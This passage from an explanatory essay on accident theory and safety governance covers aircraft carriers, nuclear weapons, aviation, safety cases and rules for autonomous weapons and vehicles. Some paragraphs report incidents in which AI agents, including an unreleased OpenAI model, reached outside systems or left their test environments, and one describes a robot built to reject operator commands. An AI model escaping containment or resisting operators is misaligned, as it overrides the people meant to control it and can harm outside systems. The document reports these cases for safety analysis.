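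Partitions make this worse because they prevent parts from sharing spare capacity. A robotaxi company could divide 80 remote assistants among four districts, 20 in each, so that a power cut in one district could not delay help in the others. The district without power would have only 20 assistants while some of the other 60 were idle. Letting idle assistants help other districts would solve this, but it would restore the connection the partition was meant to remove. A compromise is to keep a minimum number of assistants in each district and share the rest.

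Competition can lead companies to keep too little slack. Suppose spare capacity costs a company £2 million a year and prevents an outage that would otherwise happen once in ten years. The outage would cost the company £10 million and its customers £30 million. On average, the spare capacity saves £4 million a year, twice its cost, but only £1 million of that goes to the company. The company can therefore save money by cutting the spare capacity, and its rivals may have to do the same to match its prices. Customers have little chance to object, because they can't see the difference until the outage happens.

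A rule that applies to every competitor removes this advantage. An airline can't gain by flying closer to other aircraft than its rivals do, because the FAA sets the separation for all of them. Similarly, no trader can keep trading during a market-wide halt.

Armed forces on opposing sides have no such common authority. Scharre notes that they may want autonomous weapons because these could react faster to attacks and keep working when an enemy jams communications. Requiring a person to approve each target would sacrifice both advantages. Limits on area, flight time and ammunition sacrifice less. A defensive gun that covers only the water around one ship can still fire within a second, but a fault in its targeting can't harm anyone ten miles away.

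## How some organisations keep accidents rare, and whether accidents are inevitable

Limits on range and ammunition reduce the harm a faulty weapon can do, but how often it fails depends partly on the people who run it. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began in 1984 to study organisations that did dangerous work every day but had few accidents. The political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin led the work, which became the main challenge to Perrow's view that some accidents are inevitable.

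### Work on a flight deck

The group studied an electricity grid, air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. On a carrier, jets take off and land on a short, moving deck among fuel and live bombs, and many of the crew are about 20 years old. Half the officers leave each year, and almost the whole crew changes every 40 months. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, concluded that this turnover helps, because nearly everyone is always teaching one job and learning another, and newcomers question old habits. Long-serving specialists, who move between similar ships, keep knowledge from being lost.

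Perrow had doubted that one organisation could combine central and local control. An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but the researchers saw officers plan the next day's flights by argument and negotiation. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck had a duty to stop flights if they saw a danger, and was not punished for being wrong.

The best evidence that training matters came from one ship, whose preparation the Navy had cut by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and the researchers judged that the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher, though they did not count accidents.

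The organisational psychologist Karl Weick and two colleagues later summarised the group's findings as five habits. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) applies them to AI. Staff look for kinds of failure they have not yet seen, and treat a quiet period as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough. They seek more than one explanation for an odd event, keep a few people watching the whole operation, practise improvising, and let whoever has the relevant expertise decide.

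### Whether these organisations were a fair test

Dulac, Marais and Leveson object that the organisations were safe partly because they had plenty of slack. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft, and controllers keep airliners well apart. Dulac and colleagues therefore think the studies support Perrow. They also argue that the organisations were not complex, since La Porte described their staff as having "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side. This second argument is less convincing, because Rochlin and colleagues wrote that nobody, on or off the ship, could know the content and order of every task.

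The sailor's authority to stop flights also depends on slack. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the sailor is allowed only to call off a landing, and doing so is nearly always safe when the sky around the ship is empty. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may come close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and there have been such near misses. A local decision is safe only if the designers have made sure that it can't cause trouble elsewhere.

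The choice of cases also weakens the argument. According to Bourrier (2011), the researchers decided in advance which organisations counted as highly reliable. To test whether the five habits prevent accidents, they also needed to look for those habits in organisations with poor records. Roberts counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. By the 3/*n* rule, 30,000 operations without such a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below one in 10,000, a rate that would be unacceptable for an airline.

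Naval flying has become safer. Flight Safety Australia reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. These figures do not account for changes in the number of flights or separate the effect of culture from that of better equipment. For example, carriers gained angled decks, which let a pilot who misses the arresting wires take off again instead of running into parked aircraft.

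A good culture can also fail quickly. When the American submarine Greeneville hit a Japanese fishing boat, two crew members had not questioned their commanding officer's actions, although their jobs required them to. APSF (2003), the newsletter of a patient-safety foundation, describes a highly reliable organisation becoming unreliable within hours.

Leveson and colleagues also criticise Perrow. They accept that complex systems are likely to have more accidents, but object that he classified whole industries when designs within an industry differ. Airliners belong in the dangerous corner of the chart and rarely crash, whereas mining ranks low and has killed many people. They are mistaken, however, to cite accidents at chemical plants as evidence against his placing of manufacturing, because he had put chemical plants in the dangerous corner. Perrow also admitted that a rough idea of each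 system's accident record may have influenced where he placed it. If so, the chart is not independent evidence of what causes accidents.

In their view, both schools pay too much attention to failures. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part had met its specification, so more reliable parts would not have saved it. Engineers had expected the sensors to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software treated this as a landing and shut down the engines.

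### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan looked for a harder case and chose the American nuclear arsenal. Its managers had money, discipline and every reason to prevent an accident, but their weapons also had to be ready for use within minutes. Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) compares what the two theories predict. Borrie (2014), in *A Limit to Safety*, reproduces the comparison, part of which appears here in simpler words:

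| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The organisation's first priority | One of several competing goals |
| Backups | Make a reliable whole from unreliable parts | Add hidden interactions and encourage risk-taking |
| Learning | Staff learn from accidents, trials and simulations | Denial and faulty reports prevent learning |

Sagan found many unreported close calls and concluded that the evidence fitted normal accident theory better. Borrie describes several incidents from the period. In 1961, two four-megaton bombs fell from a bomber over North Carolina, and a single low-voltage switch kept one from exploding after its other safety devices failed. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused a false warning of a massive Soviet missile attack.

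Organisations have a mixed record of learning from accidents. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* reports that the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air the day after one crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. But many accidents had already happened by then. In the 1970s, according to Borrie, the Air Force resisted fitting more safety devices to its warheads because it preferred to spend the money on new weapons.

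No nuclear weapon has exploded by accident, so a supporter of high-reliability theory can read the same close calls as proof that the safeguards worked. To choose between these readings, we need to know what stopped each close call from becoming a disaster. The switch in North Carolina was a planned safeguard, though the last of several. In other cases, according to a Chatham House study that Borrie cites, only a person who distrusted the system's warnings prevented nuclear use. Even these cases do not settle the question, because high-reliability researchers count such independent judgement among an organisation's strengths.

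The clean record is also short. By the 3/*n* rule, about 80 years without an accidental explosion rule out only an annual risk above roughly 4 per cent. Sagan wanted those who call the arsenal safe to prove it without relying on "a perfect safety record that never really existed". He did not blame incompetence. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes the book's conclusion that the military did worse than the public knew, but better than anyone should have expected.

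### Software built without its users

Both theories concentrate on what happens after a system enters service. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) traces several military accidents to the contractors who wrote the software. The US military has usually bought software built by the "waterfall" method, in which developers settle the requirements first and users try the product only near the end, when changes are expensive.

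The clearest example is from the 1991 Gulf War, when a Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers because its clock became less accurate the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they assumed that crews would restart the computer often. Better knowledge of how soldiers used the machine would have been enough to prevent these deaths, without a new theory of complexity.

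Ding then examines four cases in detail:

| Case | What went wrong or right | Link to development |
|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | The crew reported that a climbing Iranian airliner was descending, and shot it down, killing 290 people | The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, although an engineer had asked for this |
| Patriot shootdowns, 2003 | The batteries misidentified friendly aircraft | Testers had found the problem, but too late to change the basic design |
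| USS John S. McCain, 2017 | Confusion over which station was steering led to a collision that killed ten sailors | Touch screens replaced mechanical controls, which most sailors later said they preferred |
| Kabul evacuation, 2021 | Planning software slowed down under a surge of flights, and programmers fixed it within 12 hours | The Air Force's own programmers worked closely with users |

Some of this evidence also fits the older theories. In one reconstruction of the Vincennes accident, the computer gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a Navy aircraft that was landing. Crew members who asked about the old number would have received data on the wrong aircraft. Perrow might have called this an unforeseeable interaction, but Ding argues that the designers should have foreseen it and added an alert. The McCain's captain often ran the navigation system in backup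 mode, partly because some of its automatic functions were hard to understand. High-reliability researchers value such local adjustments, but this one removed built-in safeguards.

The cases show convincingly how poor contact with users can contribute to an accident. They are weaker evidence that the waterfall method makes accidents more common, because the method was standard and almost any accident with military software from those years would involve it. A fair comparison would include waterfall projects that worked well and closely supervised projects that failed. Ding also acknowledges that the Kabul software was proven in only one operation.

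### Why airliners crash so rarely

Airliners are the strongest counterexample to Perrow. They are complex and fly fast with little room for error, yet their critical systems seem to fail less than once in a billion hours. No test programme could have shown this in advance. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) asks how regulators nevertheless judged their reliability correctly.

Officially, regulators test the parts and use a model to combine the results. Downer doubts that this can explain their accuracy, because nobody can be sure that a test resembles real use in every way that matters. For instance, engineers test whether an engine can survive hitting a bird by firing freshly killed birds into it from a cannon, but they still disagree about what kind of bird to use, how many to fire and at what speed.

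Downer argues that, in practice, regulators look at how earlier aircraft have performed, check that the new one differs only slightly, and expect it to do about as well. This works because manufacturers change their designs very slowly. Although electronic flight controls and composite materials both saved fuel, manufacturers put them in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades.

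Investigators also study each failure closely, sometimes for years. After two De Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that stress concentrated at the corners of the rectangular windows had started cracks. Pressure tests had not revealed this. Airliners now have oval windows, and the lesson still applies because the basic design of airliners has stayed the same.

*The Aviation Paradox* contrasts ordinary airliners with Concorde, which flew twice as fast and needed new wings, alloys and landing gear. Concorde had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, a rate Downer considers at least ten times worse than that of ordinary airliners. The comparison is suggestive, but with only one crash, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about one in 9,000 flights to one in 2 million.

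There are too few nuclear reactors for their operating record to demonstrate a failure rate as low as one per billion hours. If 400 of them had run without a break for 60 years, they would have accumulated about 210 million hours, a fourteenth of the 3 billion needed. Designs also vary so much that experience with one reactor is a poor guide to another.

So the rate of accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems can be reduced, and in that sense accidents are not inevitable. Aviation reduced its accident rate enormously, but this took about 70 years, thousands of similar aircraft, many fatal crashes and a willingness to turn down attractive inventions. Perrow's pessimism is more reasonable for a technology that is new, rare or fast-changing, or one whose first bad accident would be intolerable.

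The aviation industry can also lose these habits. To compete with Airbus, Boeing fitted larger engines to the existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, then added software to correct the handling. The software, which relied on a single sensor, contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had presented the 737 MAX as a variant of a proven design, but Downer notes in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that no rule can define exactly what counts as a light modification. The article is about a panel that blew out of another 737 MAX in January 2024, apparently because workers had left out bolts. Downer sees such a simple mistake as a worse sign than an obscure one, since a company that misses bolts is unlikely to take care over subtler dangers.

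### Whether AI developers can learn this way

AI developers gain experience much faster than aircraft makers. A service that sends 100 million replies a day reaches a billion in ten days. But the product may change before anyone has understood its failures.

The record of earlier models can be a fairly good guide to familiar kinds of misbehaviour in a new model, as it was for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but it is little help in predicting new kinds, like the one that appeared in GPT-5.1.

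Learning from failures is also harder with AI than in aviation. An engineer can replace a rectangular window without affecting the engines, but retraining a network to remove one fault may change other behaviour. Wrong answers and badly chosen actions by an AI agent may also go unnoticed, unlike a plane crash. Developers could learn from failures more as aviation does by keeping the software around the model stable. For example, they can keep rules about which files an agent may open when the model changes, and improve those rules after each incident.

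Ding favours frequent changes and Downer slow ones, but both can be right at different stages. Frequent trials with users help to find a confusing display before a system enters service, when a mistake does little harm. Once the system is in service, each change can create a new interaction. Even in Kabul, the programmers tried their corrections in a separate copy of the system first, and Ding doubts that continuous updates would suit nuclear command and control.

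Dietterich instead concludes from the carrier studies that nobody should use AI where the people around it cannot work reliably. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events and identified 234 wanted people, but about 91 per cent of the alarms were false. Staff in a control room could check each alarm, but an officer with a body camera could not do so while facing someone who might be armed.

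### Near misses and incident reports

Organisations that cannot tolerate many accidents can learn from near misses, which are much more common. Suppose an accident requires three independent failures, each present on one flight in 100. All three will coincide on one flight in a million, but exactly two will coincide on about 300 in a million. Even if crews report only a tenth of these near misses, investigators will have about 30 chances to find the problem for each accident.

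Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, proposes that such a system could bridge the two theories, because an organisation can accept that incidents will keep happening and still use them to prevent disasters. The system works only if someone recognises the danger and passes the information on.

People hide mistakes if they expect punishment. American aviation therefore has a reporting system, run by NASA, that lets pilots and controllers describe their errors without blame. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, recommend something similar for AI. AI companies have an advantage over airlines because they can search stored records for incidents that nobody reported, as Anthropic did after its agents reached outside systems. But outsiders see those records only if the company shares them.

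Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely largely on news reports. Developers can use them to learn about kinds of failure that have already happened elsewhere. They are much less useful for measuring risk, because they over-represent dramatic events and do not record how often people used each system without trouble.

### When luck looks like safety

People can draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. On flights before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had seen hot gas damage the sealing rings in the shuttle's boosters. Each time, the shuttle came back safely, and managers became more willing to accept the damage. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat a breach of their own safety standards as normal because nothing terrible has followed. This can happen without anyone being reckless.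 The night before the launch, engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that flying was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe.

Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The 24 earlier successes were very weak evidence of safety, because they ruled out only a failure rate above about 12 per cent. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a mission starts with a 1 in 1,000 risk of an accident, and that managers relax a rule after every ten successes, doubling the risk each time. They would have a 73 per cent chance of completing 50 missions without an accident, although each of the last ten would carry 16 times the original risk. Most such managers could therefore cite a perfect record when they relaxed the next rule.

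Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are open to the same drift. They identify four causes:

- Competition makes safety work look like delay.
- A release without a disaster seems to confirm that the tests were good enough.
- Warnings from safety staff may not reach the people who decide on releases.
- Companies largely write, run and enforce their own safety tests, much as Boeing's employees did some of the regulator's work on the 737 MAX.

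They cite a review of 33 studies that found such drift in every industry it covered, including oil, rail and healthcare. The three cases they examine themselves, Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, all ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often drift leads to disaster. They also concede that their evidence on AI companies, such as the public departures of safety researchers, is consistent with drift but does not prove it. AI companies employ many people who study these dangers, and a company that changes its safety policy may be acting on something it has learned rather than drifting.

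Their advice on staged release draws on the Challenger decision. If a model moves to the next stage unless someone proves it dangerous, each stage that passes without an accident becomes a reason to go faster. They would require positive evidence of safety before each stage, and give the power to stop a release to people who do not report to those in charge of releasing the model. Each model would need new evidence, because the previous model's clean record might have been luck.

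Barkett and colleagues also propose a way to tell whether a company is learning or drifting. If it is learning, changes to its safety policy should tend to follow new findings about risk. If it is drifting, the policy should loosen after competitors release new models. Companies publish successive versions of these policies, so researchers could already make the comparison.

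## Judging whether the evidence is enough

Barkett and colleagues want developers to give positive evidence of safety before each stage of a release, so someone has to judge when the evidence is enough. Tests, proofs and hazard analyses all leave gaps, so engineers in several industries combine the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required one for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988 killed 167 people.

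### A safety case for a delivery robot

A safety case starts with a top claim and divides it into sub-claims narrow enough for evidence to support. It should also include the assumptions behind each sub-claim and any remaining doubts.

Suppose a company wants to deliver parcels with small robots that travel along pavements. Its top claim is that the robots are safe enough to work in one town centre, by day, at walking pace. "Safe enough" needs a number, such as fewer than one serious injury per million deliveries.

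| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot never touches a person | 3,000 staged encounters without contact, and a proof of its stopping distance | The brakes grip as well as in the trials | Few trials included small children |
| It enters a road only on a pedestrian signal | Simulated crossings and a six-month pilot | The signals work | Roadworks may have temporary signals |
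| If it gets stuck, an operator responds within a minute | Records from 20 robots in the pilot | Few robots need help at once | No city-wide fault occurred during the pilot |

Setting out the argument this way exposes missing steps. By the 3/*n* rule, the staged encounters show only that the robot touches someone in fewer than one encounter in 1,000. To support the figure of one serious injury per million deliveries, the company must also argue that a light robot at walking pace rarely hurts anyone badly. A reviewer can then ask for evidence of that.

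Suppose a robot is waiting on a kerb ramp for the crossing signal. A wheelchair user crossing from the other side needs the same ramp. The robot detects a person close by and stays still, as its designers intended, and the wheelchair user is stuck in the road when the traffic starts to move. The robot has touched nobody and has not entered the road. An operator who responds within a minute may still be too late.

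All three sub-claims are still true, but the top claim may be false. The company inferred it from the sub-claims by wrongly assuming that a robot could hurt people only by touching them or by entering traffic. Ten times as many trials of each sub-claim would not reveal this mistake, but a reviewer might find it by asking how someone could be hurt even if every sub-claim held. The company could then make the robot back away from the ramp, but the robot would be moving with a person close by, so the trials behind the first sub-claim would no longer be enough.

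Reviewers can put rough numbers on their doubts. If they are 98 per cent sure of each of the three sub-claims, and the doubts are independent, they can be 94 per cent sure of all three. If they also see a 5 per cent chance that the company has missed an important route to harm, their confidence falls to 89 per cent. A town might accept that for slow robots it can take off the streets in an afternoon, but it would be far too low for a nuclear reactor. The decision therefore depends on how much harm a mistake could do and how easily someone could reverse it, as well as on the evidence.

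### How developers use the approach

Farrell and colleagues describe a safety case for a drone that inspects underground mines, where it cannot use GPS and may lose its radio signal. They focused on the drone's ability to retrace its path and land safely after a failure. They analysed which failures depended on one another and tested the drone in a laboratory and a simulated mine.

For self-driving vehicles, the main standard built around a safety case is UL 4600, first published in 2020, with Koopman leading the drafting. It is voluntary in the United States and sets no minimum number of test miles and no pass mark. It lists many hazards and common mistakes that a company must address or give a reason for leaving out, which helps a team find omissions that others have made. It also requires an independent assessment and measurements during service that show whether each claim still holds.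 The delivery company, for example, could track how often operators take longer than a minute to respond.

A safety case can go out of date whenever the system or its surroundings change. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey which found that engineers mostly update safety cases by hand, at high cost and with frequent errors. They propose linking each claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it. If a monitor detects that an assumption has failed, or if confidence in a claim drops below a set level such as 95 per cent, software reopens the claim. After an update, engineers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then decide which evidence to renew first based on its cost and importance for safety.

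Abeywickrama and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that patrols a nuclear store. The robot slows down if radiation passes one threshold, and stops to await retrieval at a higher one. In both cases it rejects commands so that its operators cannot override the safe behaviour. But a stopped robot that nobody can command might block an exit, and no monitor would reopen the safety case unless someone had listed a clear exit as an assumption. So far they have built only the part that works during design, which rewrites the argument when certain requirements or proof results change.

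OpenAI began to require safety cases in 2026. In August, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a cybersecurity test, the company said its safety rules were out of date, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's November publication *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced the safety cases, along with reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and before it is released. A review before staff use comes too late to prevent an accident during research, so OpenAI still depends on containment at that stage.

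### Arguments written after the decision

A company usually writes its own safety case, often after spending years and a great deal of money on the product. Its engineers may then look for evidence that supports release and stop when they have enough. In a 2011 paper on safety cases in regulation, Leveson warned that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't.

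The best-known example is the loss of a British military aircraft, a Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, probably because leaking fuel reached a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's recent safety case had missed this danger. Those involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

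Leveson proposes that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. Some safety cases include this step by listing every known reason why a claim might be false. If a team lists ten reasons and rules out eight, it reports eight out of ten and names the other two. This score is not a probability. A team can also score three out of three by listing only three easy reasons, so someone else should be able to add to the list.

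Another answer is independent review. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The leaders who decide are also responsible for the company's commercial success. OpenAI has since supported California bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors. Outside reviewers help most if they can run their own tests and do not depend on the developer for future work.

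### What current rules require

Few rules for autonomous systems require a full safety case. The table compares four sets of rules by whether they require tests, an argument or monitoring after release, and whether anyone can withdraw the system.

| Rules | Tests | Argument | Monitoring | Power to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US weapons directive (2023 text) | Yes, in realistic conditions | Partly: officials check a list of conditions | Yes | The military's own commanders and officials |
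| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Yes | Only through a voluntary code | Serious incidents | The European Commission |
| US federal rules for driverless cars | No test of driving ability before release | No | Crash reports | Recalls |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The vehicle must meet a legal test of self-driving | Left to detailed rules | Yes | The government |

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

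The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) applies to weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Testing must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". The aim is sensible, but testers can only search widely and hope that such behaviour appears.

Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. At the second review, they check that someone will monitor the weapon in use and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from those already approved. Any change after the first operational tests requires further testing to make sure critical safety features still work.

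The directive has large exceptions. A supervised weapon that defends a base against sudden or massed attacks by missiles or aircraft does not need the senior reviews. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably be exempt, although it would still need testing. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews if the military need is urgent. Apparently no review had been completed by 2023. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had needed one or any that did had received a waiver. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks.

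On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Just Security described the update as still pending in July, and public reports don't make clear whether the department met the September deadline. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that he was concerned a rapid revision could put troops and allies at risk, and asked what the department would do if it shortened testing or limited human judgement.

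CSIS argues that the update to the directive should also cover software that chooses targets and directs other weapons. People tend to apply the directive to individual drones or missiles, but one program may soon assign targets to thousands of them. Reviewers could approve every drone separately and still miss a common-mode failure because they never examined the program that connects them.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved legislation that would write the reviews into law, require fail-safes that restore manual control, and set up a database of failures and near misses. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, called its path to final passage uncertain and noted that the Pentagon had proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of its operational testing office, which would judge the weapons.

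Practice can fall short of policy. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, asked officials about ten military AI projects. Officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment, and officials on four said their project's requirements did not follow the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

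### The EU AI Act and tests before release

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". This category normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by fining developers and restricting or withdrawing models.

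A voluntary code of practice adds something close to a safety case. Companies that sign it must justify why each model's risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the EU's and California's requirements, covers the company's released models and, in some cases, models it uses internally.

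The incidents in which AI agents left their test environments have raised a dispute about when these duties begin. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue the law therefore does not cover hazardous tests. But the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's computers is acting in the real world. However, the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accident does not fit that definition well. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, so there may soon be an official answer. If the exemption does cover these tests, the law will not apply during some of the most dangerous use of a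 model.

### Driverless vehicles

No US federal agency approves a self-driving system before it carries passengers. Companies must report certain crashes, and NHTSA can seek a recall. Waymo corrected its software for school buses and construction zones through this process. This approach depends on finding problems after release, so it works best for failures that are frequent and individually small.

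California also requires permits, which it can suspend. In October 2023 it suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise, three weeks after a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally a safe response to a collision, but here it injured her further.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the government more control before release. A vehicle legally counts as self-driving only if ministers authorise it, under safety principles meant to ensure that such vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Ministers can later suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

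### Rules that change with the evidence

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that regulators should act early and revise their rules as they learn. They object to the EU AI Act defining systemic risk partly by "reasonably foreseeable" harm, because failures in connected systems often spread in ways nobody foresaw. The objection is strongest when applied to the exact path a failure takes. A regulator can still foresee the harm itself, such as a blocked ambulance, and require protection against it.

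Kolt and colleagues argue for acting early because harm can grow quickly. If the damage from a fault doubles every week as it spreads through connected systems, waiting five weeks for better evidence multiplies the damage by 32, while five weeks of extra precautions cost only five times as much as one week. They therefore suggest that regulators should sometimes act on incomplete evidence, such as the interim results of attempts to make a model misbehave. They add that a late intervention may be useless even if the evidence for it is much better, as when a country closes its borders after a disease has spread.

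Precaution can also do harm. If regulators had kept Waymo's cars off the road until the company could prove a low death rate, and people had driven the same 271 million miles, there would have been about 840 more crashes with injuries. Kolt and colleagues accept that precaution is justified only in some cases, and base the decision mainly on how closely a system is connected to others. One robotaxi crash doesn't usually cause others, so regulators have time to learn. They have much less time if an AI agent controls part of a power grid.

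Existing rules allow for revision but seldom specify what information should trigger a change, as Kolt and colleagues observe. They think this flexibility may be an advantage, because nobody can list every contingency. But it also means officials under pressure can always wait for more evidence, or loosen a rule without any. NSPM-11's yearly reviews could make the weapons directive safer or simply speed up deployment. A safety case that states in advance what would invalidate it gives regulators a definite reason to act, at least for the failures its writers thought of.

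### Refusing some deployments

Perrow thought society should abandon some technologies, and some developers and legislators now apply similar reasoning to particular uses of AI. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough". Liang describes the Pentagon's response in February and March 2026 as unprecedented coercion.

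A supplier may be able to refuse only before delivery. Under NSPM-11, government contracts must prevent suppliers from disabling mission-critical AI systems without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). This rule has a safety reason, since a system that shuts down during a battle can also get people killed. But it means only the government can withdraw a faulty model quickly, even though the supplier may be the first to learn of the fault.

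The general argument for refusing is that some failures are so harmful that no available evidence could justify the risk. A small remaining doubt about a safety case might be acceptable for a delivery robot, but hardly for a system that could start a nuclear war. The Senate committee's text would therefore forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, whatever the test results.

CSIS replies that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is already using fully autonomous weapons in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. But it proposes beginning experiments in training exercises, which a country could do while still refusing to use the weapons in combat. Amodei also left room for better evidence. His refusal applied to the systems of the time, and he allowed that autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.
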